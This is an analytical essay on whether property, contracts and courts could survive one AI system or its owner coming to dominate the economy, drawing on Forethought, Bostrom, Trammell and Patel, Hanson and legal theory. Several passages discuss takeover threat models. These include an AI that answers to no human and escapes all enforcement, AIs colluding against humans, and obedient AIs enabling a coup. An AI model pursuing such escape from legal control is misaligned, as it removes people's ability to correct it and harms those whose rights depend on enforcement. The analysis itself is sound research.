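# Would the rule of law, contracts and finance survive if one AI system dominated the economy?

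## What dominance means and what it would take for the law to survive

In many scenarios about very advanced artificial intelligence, a single AI system, or the firm or state that controls it, comes to produce most of the world's output. The same scenarios assume that people still own homes and shares, courts settle disputes, and governments collect taxes. Critics doubt that such dominance and a working legal order can exist together. Their inconsistency objection is that the legal order depends on enforcement, which dominance would remove. A share or a contract is worth something because somebody can make the other side honour it, and a party that dominates everyone else may be too powerful for anyone to compel.

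Whether the objection succeeds depends a good deal on what "dominance" means and on what counts as the law surviving.

### Records, courts and enforcers

In practice, owning a flat means having one's name in a land registry. If a stranger moves in, the owner goes to court, where a judge compares the registry entry with the facts and makes a ruling. If the stranger still refuses to leave, bailiffs or police remove him. The judge needs the registry to decide the case, and the owner needs officers who are both able and willing to enforce the ruling, even against a well-connected intruder. Most disputes end before enforcement is needed because everyone expects it to happen.

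A contract works in much the same way. The record is the signed document, and the usual remedy is an order to pay damages, which officials can collect from the loser's bank account or other assets.

A financial claim is a right to future payment, such as a share, bond, deposit or insurance policy. It depends more on the legal system than ownership of a flat does, because the owner can at least live in the flat. A thirty-year bond is an entry in a database, and its value depends on whether a court and an enforcer can still make the debtor pay decades from now. Often the debtor also keeps the record, as a bank does with its deposits.

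Expropriation means that a state or anyone else takes property without the owner's consent and without full compensation. It can happen without any change to ownership records. A party that no enforcer can reach may use someone else's flat, or stop making payments on a bond, while the registry still lists the same owner.

### The rule of law and legal continuity

The rule of law means that known, general rules, applied by independent courts, bind the powerful as well as the weak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) refers to the "mutual subordination of ruler and ruled" to law and legal institutions. Much modern writing on the subject starts from a list by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who held that rules should be general, public, prospective, coherent, clear, stable and possible to follow, and that officials' actions should match the declared rules. A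 capable AI could probably draft rules that met every requirement except the last, which depends on how the powerful behave rather than on how the rules are drafted.

Legal continuity differs from the rule of law. It means that today's property titles, contracts and courts keep their force through the change, in substance and not only in name. A legislature might pass a general law, with notice and fair hearings, that moved all large AI data centres into public ownership on poor terms. That law would end the former owners' titles, but the rule of law could survive it. Some would dispute this example. John Locke held that even the supreme power may not take a person's property without consent, and some later theorists treat the protection of property as part of the rule of law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as one contestable position among several. Existing titles could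 also survive without the rule of law, because an unconstrained ruler might choose to leave them all in place.

### Economic and coercive dominance

An ordinary monopoly is a single seller in one market. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced computer chips, and it still pays taxes and answers to Dutch courts. It is a small part of a world economy it does not control.

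Economic dominance is much larger in scale. It means that one AI system, or its owner, produces or controls most of the world's output. Coercive dominance means that one actor can defeat every coalition of the others, so nobody can force it to do anything.

Economic dominance and military dominance can each exist without the other. Suppose that one firm's AI runs factories that make 70% of world output. The factories are spread across forty countries whose armies are commanded by human officers, and the larger governments could cut the power to the firm's data centres within a day. The firm dominates the economy, but governments can still enforce a court order against it by force. Now suppose that a small laboratory's AI finds a way to disable every other party's missiles, ships and communications, and that only the laboratory has a defence. The laboratory makes perhaps 1% of world output,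 but no alliance could force it to pay even a small fine.

The inconsistency objection is strongest when the dominance is coercive. A critic who applies it to a scenario that mentions only economic dominance must also assume that economic dominance leads to coercive dominance. That assumption is plausible, since a party with most of the world's factories can build most of the world's weapons. But building them takes time, and others can act in the meantime.

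The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" covers both routes. It means a lead in technology and other means large enough to allow complete world domination. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, asks whether a country could gain such a lead by growth alone, without attacking anyone. The argument rests on a feedback loop: once AI and robots can do the work, output can buy more labour, which makes more output. In a simple version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so that output at time *t* is

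Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k a constant. Take two economies that start with 60% and 40% of the total and neither trade nor copy each other's technology. By the time the larger has grown a hundredfold, the smaller has not quite tripled, and the leader's share has gone from 60% to about 98%. Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates it would have stayed at 60%.

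The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If the rest of the world trades freely among itself, the leader must start with more than half of world output. Forethought also finds it a fairly convincing objection that laggards can copy what the leader had to invent, and that stopping them would take a large and well-coordinated effort. The analysis expressly excludes intervention by force from other countries. It therefore describes a path to economic dominance, and whether the leader also reaches coercive dominance depends largely on how such intervention would play out.

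No AI company is near either kind of dominance. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, put the revenue of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, at $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Four such quarters make $68 billion, about 0.06% of the $118.35 trillion that the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* gives for 2025. The comparison is rough because revenue includes what the company pays its suppliers, which GDP would not count as its own output, and leaves out whatever customers produce with Claude's help. On these figures, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about 870-fold to equal half of 2025 world output.

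Most of what a firm would need to become dominant is physical. Forethought imagines a company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of machines and buildings, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If the company's stock doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in nine months. Forethought at first thought such speed unlikely, estimating that doubling would take about a year soon after AI reached human level. In a later note, it calls fast doubling more plausible if counting starts after AI has rapidly improved its own software. It concludes that a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably would not, partly because the company's government would have strong security reasons to step in.

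### One system, many copies

A widely used AI model runs as many copies at once, so it is not obvious what "one AI system" refers to. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines a single AI as any body of thinking machinery, however large, that "does not seriously compete with itself". Under this definition, copies that work toward the same end are parts of one AI.

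This definition counts AIs by how they behave, so the count may not match the number of brands. Suppose one copy of a model bargains for a buyer and another for the seller. If each truly tries to get the best deal for its client, they are at least two AIs, even though their code is identical. If they quietly settle on whatever suits their maker, they are one. Systems from rival companies could also become one, for instance by jointly building a successor that represents their combined goals, a possibility mentioned in the supplement.

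The test also shows why the definition of economic dominance has to include the owner. A firm might rent out millions of copies of an AI that compete hard on behalf of their customers, and still collect the income from all of them. The firm would then be dominant even though no single AI was.

### Whom the AI answers to

In the first case, a private firm controls the AI. The law would have to bind the people who can instruct the system, namely the chief executive, the board and, indirectly, the largest shareholders. Inside the firm, the board can dismiss the chief executive and shareholders can replace the board. The home state can act from outside. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes the state as starting with far greater hard power than any company, and as able to monitor the firm and seize control of it. The internal check is weaker. As Forethought points out, a chief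 executive with a powerful enough AI might outwit the board or just ignore it. Shareholders own the firm only because courts and officials treat them as owners, so they would lose control of a firm that escaped the law.

When the AI answers to a state, the law would have to bind the head of government and the officials and commanders who direct the system. Domestic courts, the legislature and voters could bind them, but courts have no army and have long relied on officials to carry out rulings against their own superiors. Officials can also refuse unlawful orders. They are less of a check if obedient AIs do their jobs, which is one way a small group that had staged a coup could gain unusual control over a country. Other states might threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, until that state shares the model. If a coalition of governments controlled the AI, fewer outsiders could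 apply this pressure, but its members could check one another.

In the last case, the AI answers to no human, so the law would have to bind the AI itself. The usual means of enforcement are missing, because there is no director to imprison and a fine matters only if somebody can collect it. People could perhaps enforce the law while they still control the electricity and the chip factories. After that, only other AIs of similar strength might be able to.

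The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues that the presence of other AIs would not help humans. The AIs might respect one another's property and leave humans out, much as nobody calls a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs. They might even inspect each other's minds to check that a deal was honest, which humans could not do. *If Anyone Builds It* compares the situation to a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions, and require humans to obey. One can expect the humans to end up in charge without knowing when they will revolt. The comparison is persuasive if people would have as little to offer or threaten as mice do, and if the AI had no wish of its own to keep the arrangement, but it does not establish either condition.

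### Three outcomes for the law

A retired teacher who owns a flat and holds a bond issued by the dominant party would fare quite differently under each of three outcomes.

In one outcome, the law binds the dominant party. If it stops paying a bond, the bondholder sues and gets her money, even though the defendant would rather keep it. This is the rule of law in the full sense. It is easy to imagine when some government or alliance can still use force against the debtor. Under coercive dominance nobody can, which creates a commitment problem. Others do not believe the dominant party's promise if it would later gain by breaking it and nobody could stop it. Any solution would have to come from the dominant party's own design or interests. For example, it might keep a self-enforcing agreement, which each side keeps because it benefits from doing so, without an outside enforcer. Weaker parties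 can sometimes restrain a stronger one by acting together, with the help of a focal point, a rule or boundary that people settle on because each expects the others to do the same. But they cannot restrain a coercively dominant party this way, because by definition it can defeat all of them combined.

In another outcome, the dominant party imposes law on everyone else but isn't bound by it. Legal theorists call this rule by law. Thomas Hobbes defended a version of it in the seventeenth century, arguing that the sovereign should set common rules about what belongs to whom without being bound by them. The teacher's flat is then safe from her neighbours, but her bond pays only as long as the issuer chooses to pay. That may be a long time, because a ruler can have an "encompassing interest", a large enough stake in its subjects' output that it has reason to take only part of it. The teacher also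 gains some predictability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even this thin kind of legality lets people know which rules officials will apply to them, and that some scholars prefer to describe a continuum of legality rather than a sharp line between rule by law and the rule of law.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a world order in which the rule of law could survive or fail. A singleton is a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control matters such as taxation and territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could contain a huge variety of independent agents with their own aims, and a superintelligent machine might enforce a few background conditions and otherwise go almost unnoticed. Courts and markets could work normally inside such an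 order, but that does not mean courts could rule against the agency at the top. If that agency were a machine, no outside force could make it comply with a ruling.

In the remaining outcome, the legal forms stay but have no force. The registry lists the teacher's flat and the court accepts her papers, but nothing happens. Fuller wrote of dictatorships in which even the "pretense of legality" imposed only scant restraints, and he refused to call such a system law. There are plenty of human examples. ConstitutionNet's *Constitutions…in Dictatorships?* (2014) mentions the free speech guarantees in the Soviet and North Korean constitutions. I-CONnect's *Uganda at 50 and the problem of sham constitutions*, a post on a constitutional-law blog, describes how its author and the legal scholar Mila Versteeg tried to measure the gap between the rights countries promise and the rights they uphold. Countries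 that promised a great deal and delivered little scored lowest, while a country that promised almost nothing did not score too badly, however it behaved.

Such a measure needs evidence from practice, because a sham can look better on paper than the real thing. The same would be true of a dominant AI or its owner. As long as it doesn't mind paying the teacher, all three outcomes may look the same to her. The difference shows when a court rules against it over something it wants to keep.

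## The scenarios that keep the law in place, and the charge that they are inconsistent

Several writers have described a future in which AI does nearly all the work but people still legally own what it makes. Well-known versions come from the economist Robin Hanson, from the economist Philip Trammell with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and from Nick Bostrom. Each version depends on a different part of the legal system.

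### Robots, owners and a company under the law

Hanson's version is a 2009 post, *Prefer Law to Values*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He had asked his students what kind of robots they would like to have around, and most wanted weak, short-lived ones with no values of their own. Experts at a workshop he attended mostly accepted powerful robots, but thought it very important that these had the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed something, and compared the question to choosing a country to move to. People who had to move would look for a place where others wanted their skills, goods were cheap and theft was rare. They would hardly study the inhabitants' answers to a values survey. He applied the same reasoning to robots. People and robots can trade while robots are not vastly more capable. Once robots are far more capable, people are like retirees choosing a country. They have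 little work to offer, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property.

Hanson's scenario assumes that robots use the same law with humans as they use among themselves. A robot that wanted secure title to its own assets would then have some reason to protect a pensioner's account too. But the scenario has many robots, which need a way to settle disputes with one another. One reader objected in the comments that fair markets would not arise under a single centralised power. A lone dominant AI would have no peers to settle disputes with, so it would need some other reason to keep the courts open.

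Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, examine the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate over the generations unless wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt it. They think he was wrong about the past because machines needed workers, so when the rich built more machines, each machine earned less and wages rose. If robots could do every job, this would no longer happen, and the share of income going to owners of capital would rise towards 100%, compared with a historical range of 20% to 40% in rich countries. Even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income, which runs from 0 (all incomes are equal) to 1 (one person gets everything), might settle at around 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

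Their main remedy is a steep tax on capital, ideally worldwide. The tax would require courts that uphold the owners' titles and a tax office that can collect from people who own nearly everything. Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier "as long as democracy lasts", mainly because society would no longer need to reward hard work. They also note that a state or elite with an obedient robot army might find revolts much easier to put down.

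In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes a way to organise the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. In one version, governments help a single American company, "AGI Corp", get a big lead, for example by subsidising it and restricting its competitors' access to advanced chips. They may also let it buy its rivals. Private investors and governments around the world hold shares. The company stays subject to American law, so the US government can block an unsafe product or stop development until the company meets certain standards.

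Bostrom relies on property rights and company law because they are well established, and he thinks they may hold up better than an institution invented for the purpose. His scheme needs the law to make the company obey a government it might one day outgrow, and to stop the government from seizing the company, which it will be tempted to do. Much of the paper deals with this temptation, for instance by proposing data centres in several countries.

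### The objection step by step

One can write the inconsistency objection as four steps:

1. The law binds an actor only if others can sanction it, meaning that they can make it pay for breaking the law.
2. Nobody can sanction a dominant actor.
3. So the law binds a dominant actor only for as long as that actor chooses to obey.
4. So anyone who describes a future with both dominance and working law has to give the dominant actor a motive to obey.

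The first step is too strong if "binds" covers every case of obedience. Drivers stop at red lights on empty roads, and governments pay damages to people who have beaten them in court, although judges command no troops. The step is much easier to defend if "binds" means holding an actor to a rule that it would rather break. But then the conclusion is only that nobody could correct a dominant actor that changed its mind, which doesn't establish how likely such a change is.

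Sanctions also don't have to involve force. Trammell and Patel give the example of a 2010 American law that threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on all payments from the United States if they failed to report their American account holders. It led Switzerland to give up its bank secrecy. The threat cost the United States little, but the tax would have cost the Swiss banks a great deal. Trammell and Patel say that tax havens have small economies today because a country's output depends largely on its population. But with robots doing the work, a haven could attract capital until its economy was larger than those of the countries trying to sanction it.

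The second step is true by definition if the dominance is coercive. Most of the disagreement is about whether economic dominance would become coercive. Bostrom thinks a sufficiently large gap in economic development would probably also produce a gap in military power. AGI could also help an army directly, by planning operations, flying drones, speeding up weapons research and breaking into computers. Trammell and Patel say that the country with the most capital might outgrow all the others combined and then be able to threaten them.

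Neither work specifies how large the gap would have to be. As a rough illustration, suppose that the dominant party spends 5% of its output on arms, while everyone else is alarmed and spends 30%. The dominant party outspends the others only if it has more than about 86% of world output. With 70% of world output, it would spend 3.5% of the world total on arms and the others would spend 9%. With 98%, the share the leader reached in Forethought's growth example, it would outspend the others even if they spent their entire output on arms. The dominant party could also raise its own spending. If it spent 30% of its output on arms, it would be well ahead even with 70% of world output.

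A fairly small nuclear arsenal can deter a much richer opponent, so outspending every coalition is easier than defeating them all. But a breakthrough in defence or cyberattack might make a big arms budget unnecessary. The step from economic to coercive dominance is shortest for a state, which already has an army and can buy more weapons openly. A private firm would have to arm itself without its home government stopping it, or take control of that government's forces. For an AI that answers to no human, much depends on whether armies and police already rely on it.

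The step also assumes that the dominant party acts as one. The owners Trammell and Patel describe are a class of people who compete with each other. In the United States the wealthiest 1% own 54% of the publicly traded stock that households hold, but they have separate finances and no common army, and each needs courts for protection against the others. The blogger Scott Alexander describes a similar balance among AI companies in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. If several companies were in a stalemate, or many smaller institutions had their own AIs, perhaps nobody could assemble a coalition strong enough to overthrow the government, and the usual democratic rules would still apply. This balance could weaken, though. Trammell and Patel expect wealth to flow to those who start out richest and save the most, unless a tax prevents it.

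Trammell and Patel also look for a counterweight in the power to do damage. People whose labour nobody needs might still be able to cause serious harm, for instance with an engineered virus, and that ability can earn them some say in how laws are written. The two hope for something well short of the power to bring down the world, but they do not work out what it would be. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, gave two answers in a comment on the essay. First, viruses mostly endanger people, so they threaten a state less and less as machines take over its work. Second, if the threat did work, a large free population would be a danger that the state had good reason to reduce. The first answer is strong for an AI that answers to nobody, but less convincing for a firm or a state whose leaders are human, since leaders can fall ill too.

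If the first two steps hold, the third follows, but it does not establish how long the AI would keep choosing to obey. An AI might be less free than a person to change its mind overnight. Trammell and Patel mention that it may be much easier to commit AI agents to a fixed policy than people. A dominant AI with such a commitment would still be obeying the law only because of its own makeup, as in the third step, but others could have good reason to rely on it.

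The demand in the fourth step is reasonable if "motive" also covers how an AI is built. Hanson meets it for a society of many robots. Bostrom meets it in part, by giving rich and powerful people around the world a financial interest in the company's property rights. They would then have a reason to oppose a government seizure, but the company would have no new reason to obey a court. Others have since tried to supply a motive for the AIs. Guive Assadi, for example, would let them own property so that they have a stake in the legal system.

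### Contradictory, unlikely or short-lived

Critics often state the objection in a sentence or two, and it is not always clear how much they mean to claim. Kulveit complains that most economic models take secure property rights as given, although these rights depend on a state able and willing to enforce them. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, finds it odd that an AI with fantastic abilities would still be under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025. He thinks humans would more likely lose control. If they didn't, he would expect ideas about property to change considerably as goods became abundant.

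*Dos Capital* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reply to Trammell and Patel, collects more reactions. In one, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares a legal claim against a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea. *the future will be weirder than that*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the milder claim that even if researchers learn to make AI do what people intend, nobody has yet properly described a world with AGI in which current law still applies.

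The charge of inconsistency fails if it means that dominance and legal continuity contradict each other. An actor that could defeat everyone might still choose to pay its debts and obey every court order, and today's property titles would then keep their force. The two contradict each other only if "law" is defined to require outside enforcement. No actor could then be both subject to law and coercively dominant, but that would follow from the definition and would not help a bondholder predict whether she will be paid. Mowshowitz does not allege such a contradiction. He says that Trammell and Patel's conclusion obviously follows once he has added the unstated assumptions.

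He does see a tension in their treatment of property, since they expect property rights to last but also call for aggressive taxes on wealth. The two are compatible up to a point. If a general law taxes away part of a fortune every year, the owner still has a title that courts protect, but a tax of nearly 100% would amount to expropriation. Similarly, according to *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025), a summary of the debate about Bostrom's proposal, Bostrom accepts that governments could raise taxes under his scheme, but not to anywhere near 100%.

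The charge is more serious as a claim about probability. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that the scenario needs many things to be true that its authors do not mention. He lists these among others:

- Humans survive and do well.
- Humans remain the main owners of capital.
- People still make sensible investment decisions, although the AIs around them are far more intelligent.
- Private property claims hold indefinitely and at any scale.
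- A working human government can tax capital and actually collect the money.

Kulveit is unsure whether the scenario also requires democracy. The second item doesn't follow from legal continuity, because the law could stay fully in force while people lost their share of the wealth. He argues that if AIs may own property, the ones told to seek the best returns will get them, and AIs will end up with nearly all the capital without stealing anything. If AIs may not own property, it becomes hard for them to do business. He gives the example of a philanthropist who sets up a foundation for scientific progress, has AIs run it because humans would be less reliable, and lets it reinvest everything it earns. Nobody has broken the law and the AIs are doing what the founder asked, but none of the income goes to people.

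A small example shows how much can depend on the way two assumptions are related. Suppose that the probability of dominance is 0.2 and the probability of legal continuity is 0.6. If the two are independent, the probability of both is

0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

Now suppose that dominance usually destroys the legal order, so that the probability of continuity given dominance is only 0.1. The probability of both is then

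0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

That is a sixth of the earlier figure, although the two starting probabilities have not changed. The probability of continuity in the worlds without dominance would have to be 0.725 for its overall probability to stay at 0.6. A writer might therefore be right that the law will probably survive, but wrong to assume that it survives in a scenario about dominance.

Dominance could also be a sign that the law has held up well, because a company that grows large through investment and trade needs investors who trust its shares and customers who pay their bills. If the probability of continuity given dominance were 0.8, the probability of both would be 0.16. The two starting figures alone allow anything from 0 to 0.2. The critic's case depends on the conditional probability being low, and the evidence for that is the argument that economic dominance leads to coercive dominance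 and removes enforcement.

If a scenario is meant to explore what would happen if a firm became dominant, the 0.2 probability of dominance is no objection to it, because the question already assumes dominance. A valid objection would be that the law is unlikely to stay in place once a firm is dominant.

Kulveit has a more general sum about economic writing on advanced AI. He imagines an analysis that relies on ten assumptions, any one of which could reverse the result if it were false. If the usual view of each has a 60% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is

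0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. The analysis would then apply to about one possible world in 165.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the assumptions are independent. Many of those on Mowshowitz's list probably aren't, because they depend on whether people keep control of the AIs. If people do, human ownership, human government and tax collection all become much more likely. Suppose the first of ten assumptions has a 60% chance of holding and, if it does, each of the others has a 95% chance. The probability that all ten hold is then 0.6 × 0.95⁹, or about 38%. The same dependence means that if one assumption fails, others are more likely to fail too. In his comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, Kulveit argued that human control of the state depends on human officials and soldiers, the possibility of revolt, and elections, and that all of these would weaken at about the same time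 as human labour lost its value.

The sum also depends on there being exactly ten assumptions and on the result needing every one. A critic can lower the answer by splitting one assumption into two, and an author can raise it by merging them. Some failures would change the result only slightly. If tax offices collected half of what they were owed, Trammell and Patel's tax would still reduce inequality, just by less. The sum is a good warning against long chains of unstated assumptions, but its 0.6% is not an estimate for any particular scenario. Kulveit also warns that some assumptions work against each other, which could make the true figure even lower.

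Critics can also argue that dominance and the law might coexist for a while but not for long. Mowshowitz says that the world Trammell and Patel describe is nowhere near an equilibrium and would not last. If Anyone Builds It makes this kind of argument with its example of a city legally owned by mice. It predicts that the mice will lose control, but doesn't give a date or describe the new government. People often make sound predictions like this, as when an engineer says that a badly overloaded bridge will fail without knowing which lorry will bring it down.

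Someone who holds a thirty-year bond needs to know whether the legal order will outlast the bond, so a prediction without a date is of limited use to her. If the legal order has a constant 1% chance of breaking down each year, it has a 74% chance of lasting thirty years, a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If the annual chance is 0.1%, the figures are 97%, 90% and 37%. These rates are only illustrations, and the real one would surely change over time. It might be highest during the handover of power and fall later if the legal order became entrenched.

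The charge of instability therefore matters most for scenarios that cover long periods. When Patel shared the essay, he wrote about the descendants of today's AI investors "controlling all the galaxies". Mowshowitz asks how anyone would tax a galaxy, or in what sense a person would own one, when nothing can travel faster than light. Even a tiny yearly risk of collapse would add up over the time it would take to reach the nearest galaxy.

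### What the scenarios were meant to do

One defence is that a model may hold institutions fixed on purpose. An economist studying what robots would do to wages might assume that courts work as they do now, because otherwise too many things would change at once. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), by the economist Brian Albrecht, is a narrow model of this kind. Albrecht takes working markets for granted and asks what would have to be true for labour's share of income to fall to zero. Either machines must replace people perfectly in every task, or capital must keep growing without limit. For capital to grow without limit, its return must cover wear and obsolescence plus the roughly 3% to 5% a year that savers want for delaying their spending, however much capital already exists. Fast progress makes this harder, because machines go out of date sooner. Capital's share might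 therefore rise to 60% or 70% and stop there.

That result is useful even to someone who expects the courts to fail, because it bears on how dominant the owners of capital would become in the first place. Kulveit accepts narrow models if the modelers take care to say where they apply, but he objects to presenting the results as forecasts.

Trammell and Patel's essay is partly open to that complaint. They say they are only exploring what follows from Piketty's model in a world where capital drives growth, and they warn against assuming that democracy will survive by default. But they also advise readers who want their heirs to own a noticeable share of the future to start building up capital early, invest in private AI firms and take unusually large risks. That advice is good only if the shares are still worth something after the transition, which depends on courts still enforcing ownership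 as well as on the success of the robots.

Bostrom's defence is different: he offers his scheme mainly for an intermediate stage between the present and full superintelligence, after which he says governance may need fundamental changes. He calls the scheme very imperfect and wants people to compare it with realistic alternatives, such as a national project modelled on the Manhattan Project. The shortness of the stage helps his case considerably, since even a 5% annual risk of legal breakdown would leave a 77% chance of getting through five years without one. He also expects governance to come under great strain during this stage, and thinks that regulation alone could not keep up if AI advanced very quickly.

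Some critics doubt that even the US government could credibly promise to respect investors' rights in such a company. Algon reports Bostrom's reply that this affects how likely the scheme is but doesn't make it less desirable. He adds that investors still buy large amounts of American bonds, so they seem to trust the government's financial promises. This is a fair defence of the proposal, but Bostrom largely concedes the critics' point about probability.

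The short period doesn't remove the problem for shareholders either. Someone might buy shares in AGI Corp during the intermediate stage, but most of the profits that made them worth buying might come only after the AI had transformed the economy, when Bostrom no longer claims that his scheme would apply.

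## Why the powerful keep rules, and whether one dominant AI would

The inconsistency objection raises the question of why a party that could break the law would keep obeying it. Powerful people today obey largely because of how others would respond if they didn't. A billionaire who tried to seize his neighbour's land would face police, judges, banks and his own employees, each of whom would act against him partly because they expect the others to. Theorists who explain law this way call it an equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by abandoning alone. Their theory explains fairly well why strong parties respect weak ones, and it also implies conditions under which the strong would stop.

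### Law as a way of acting together

The political scientist Barry Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the protection of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. In the simplest case, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups to stay in power. Any group that resists him suffers losses, and a group that resists alone fails. So he can seize one group's property whenever the other does not resist, and he can encourage the other group to stay out by sharing what he takes. The groups are safe only if each will resist an attack on the other.

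A constitution can help by giving them a focal point. Weingast applies the idea to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. King James II had alienated both main political factions, and the settlement that followed named specific acts forbidden to a monarch, such as raising taxes without Parliament's consent. Both factions then knew what they would resist together. The agreement was self-enforcing because a monarch who wanted to keep the throne had good reason to respect the limits.

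Weingast's citizens still have a ruler who governs them. With the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, he later showed that coordination could support a legal order with no government at all. Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, imagine two buyers who regularly pay the same seller in advance. Now and then the seller gets a chance to cut a corner, which saves him the cost *c* of doing the job properly and leaves one buyer with worthless goods. The buyers' only weapon is to stop buying for one period. If the price is P, and δ is the value today of a pound earned next period, each boycotter costs the seller δ(P − c). Two boycotters deter him and one does not if

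δ(P − c) < c < 2δ(P − c)

Suppose the price is £10, the cost is £6 and δ is 0.9. Cheating saves the seller £6. One boycotter would cost him £3.60, so he would still cheat, but two would cost him £7.20, so he would deliver proper goods.

The buyer who got good value has to give up a useful purchase to punish a wrong done to a stranger, and she does it to protect herself. If she kept buying, the other buyer and the seller would conclude that she no longer thought the rules worth defending. Nobody would expect a joint boycott again, and the seller could cheat her too.

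The buyers also have to agree on what counts as cheating, which is hard when each judges by her own needs. An institution such as a merchants' guild or a council of village elders can settle this by giving public rulings, even if it cannot enforce them. People will keep defending its rulings only if they expect the same rules to help them later. Hadfield and Weingast use this to explain why law tends to be general, stable, impersonal and open to new complaints.

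The model works only if the seller gains from selling to the buyers. Otherwise P − c would be zero, and no number of boycotters could deter him. A boycott by people would likewise fail to deter an AI that could make everything it wanted. In the model, a buyer also has no reason to join a boycott if the guild never upholds her own complaints.

Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, conclude that the rule of law is an equilibrium produced by institutions, beliefs and behaviour together, rather than a feature of particular institutions. A country could therefore keep every judge and land registry and still lose the rule of law if people stopped expecting one another to act on rulings.

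### Creatures too weak to resent us

*An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* lists three conditions that economists commonly set for a constitution to enforce itself. It must state clear limits on the ruler, benefit both the ruler and the citizens, and serve the "politically important groups", a condition that does not protect groups without political importance.

David Hume described such a group in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among humans, but so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought people would have a duty of humanity to treat these creatures gently, but no duty of justice toward them, and the creatures could own nothing that their masters wanted. He thought animals were plainly in this position. He also wrote that Europeans had been tempted to see American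 Indians in the same way, and had abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart included "approximate equality" among the facts about people that make law necessary and possible. He argued that nobody is strong enough to dominate others for long without help, since even the strongest person has to sleep. He recognised that people might not have been so equal, and noted that states differ so much in strength that sanctions between them cannot work as punishment does within a country. An AI running in many data centres lacks the sleeper's weakness, because it never has to shut down everywhere at once.

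The economist Herschel Grossman argues that a constitution can replace civil conflict only if the parties to a dispute choose to abide by it. A side that expects to win a conflict easily has much less reason to do so.

Hume's condition is too strict if it means that every owner must be able to defend himself. A baby can inherit a house, and an adult who steals it will probably go to prison. The baby can't retaliate, but other adults enforce its rights, and they are roughly as strong as the thief. The weak can have secure property as long as power is spread widely enough among those who enforce the rules.

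### Five parties and a robbery

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, has used this point to argue that law might protect people even from AIs that care nothing for them. She argues that in a large society without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants and everyone suffers from constant conflict. Law ends this because a very large group commits in advance to siding with victims. Grace is objecting to the reasoning that a far more capable AI would take a person's property whenever it could use it better than the owner, by enough to outweigh any losses from the theft. She says this reasoning considers one AI and one person in isolation.

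Grace gives two reasons why such a group would hold together, and neither depends on human psychology. First, plotting against it is dangerous because anyone the plotters approach may report them. If each recruit has a 5% chance of doing so, a plot that needs 100 recruits has a 0.6% chance of staying secret, compared with 90% for a plot that needs two. Second, one successful robbery makes the next more likely, because everyone has seen that a majority will join in.

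A small example shows how the second reason works. Suppose that five parties, A to E, hold 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of all power. Power adds up when parties combine, and whoever takes a party's property gets its power too. A and B together have 55%, so they can rob E. If they split the proceeds equally, the shares become:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
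| After | 35 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 0 |

The robbery makes B richer but less safe. Before it, A and C together had exactly half of all power and could not beat the rest. Now they have 55%, and B is their richest target. B might try to prevent this by staying with A and robbing C and D as well. That would leave A with 52.5% and B with 47.5%, and A could then rob B alone.

B has swapped a safe 25% for a risky 30%. B benefits from the swap only if it adds less than a one-in-six chance that B later loses everything. For A, the limit is one in seven. Both limits would be lower if owners who feared robbery stopped investing, because there would then be less for anyone to buy.

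Now suppose the shares are 60%, 15%, 10%, 10% and 5%. The other four have 40% between them, so no coalition can stop A. A can rob any of them without a partner and has no reason to fear being robbed next. Grace makes an exception for this case, granting that a party with more power than everyone else combined need not worry about the law.

The protection can fail before anyone reaches half. If five parties hold 48%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 7%, the other four can stop A, the largest, only if they all resist. A needs to buy off only the weakest to reach 55%.

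These are shares of power, not output, so a firm whose AI made 60% of the world's goods would not be the 60% party until it also had coercive dominance.

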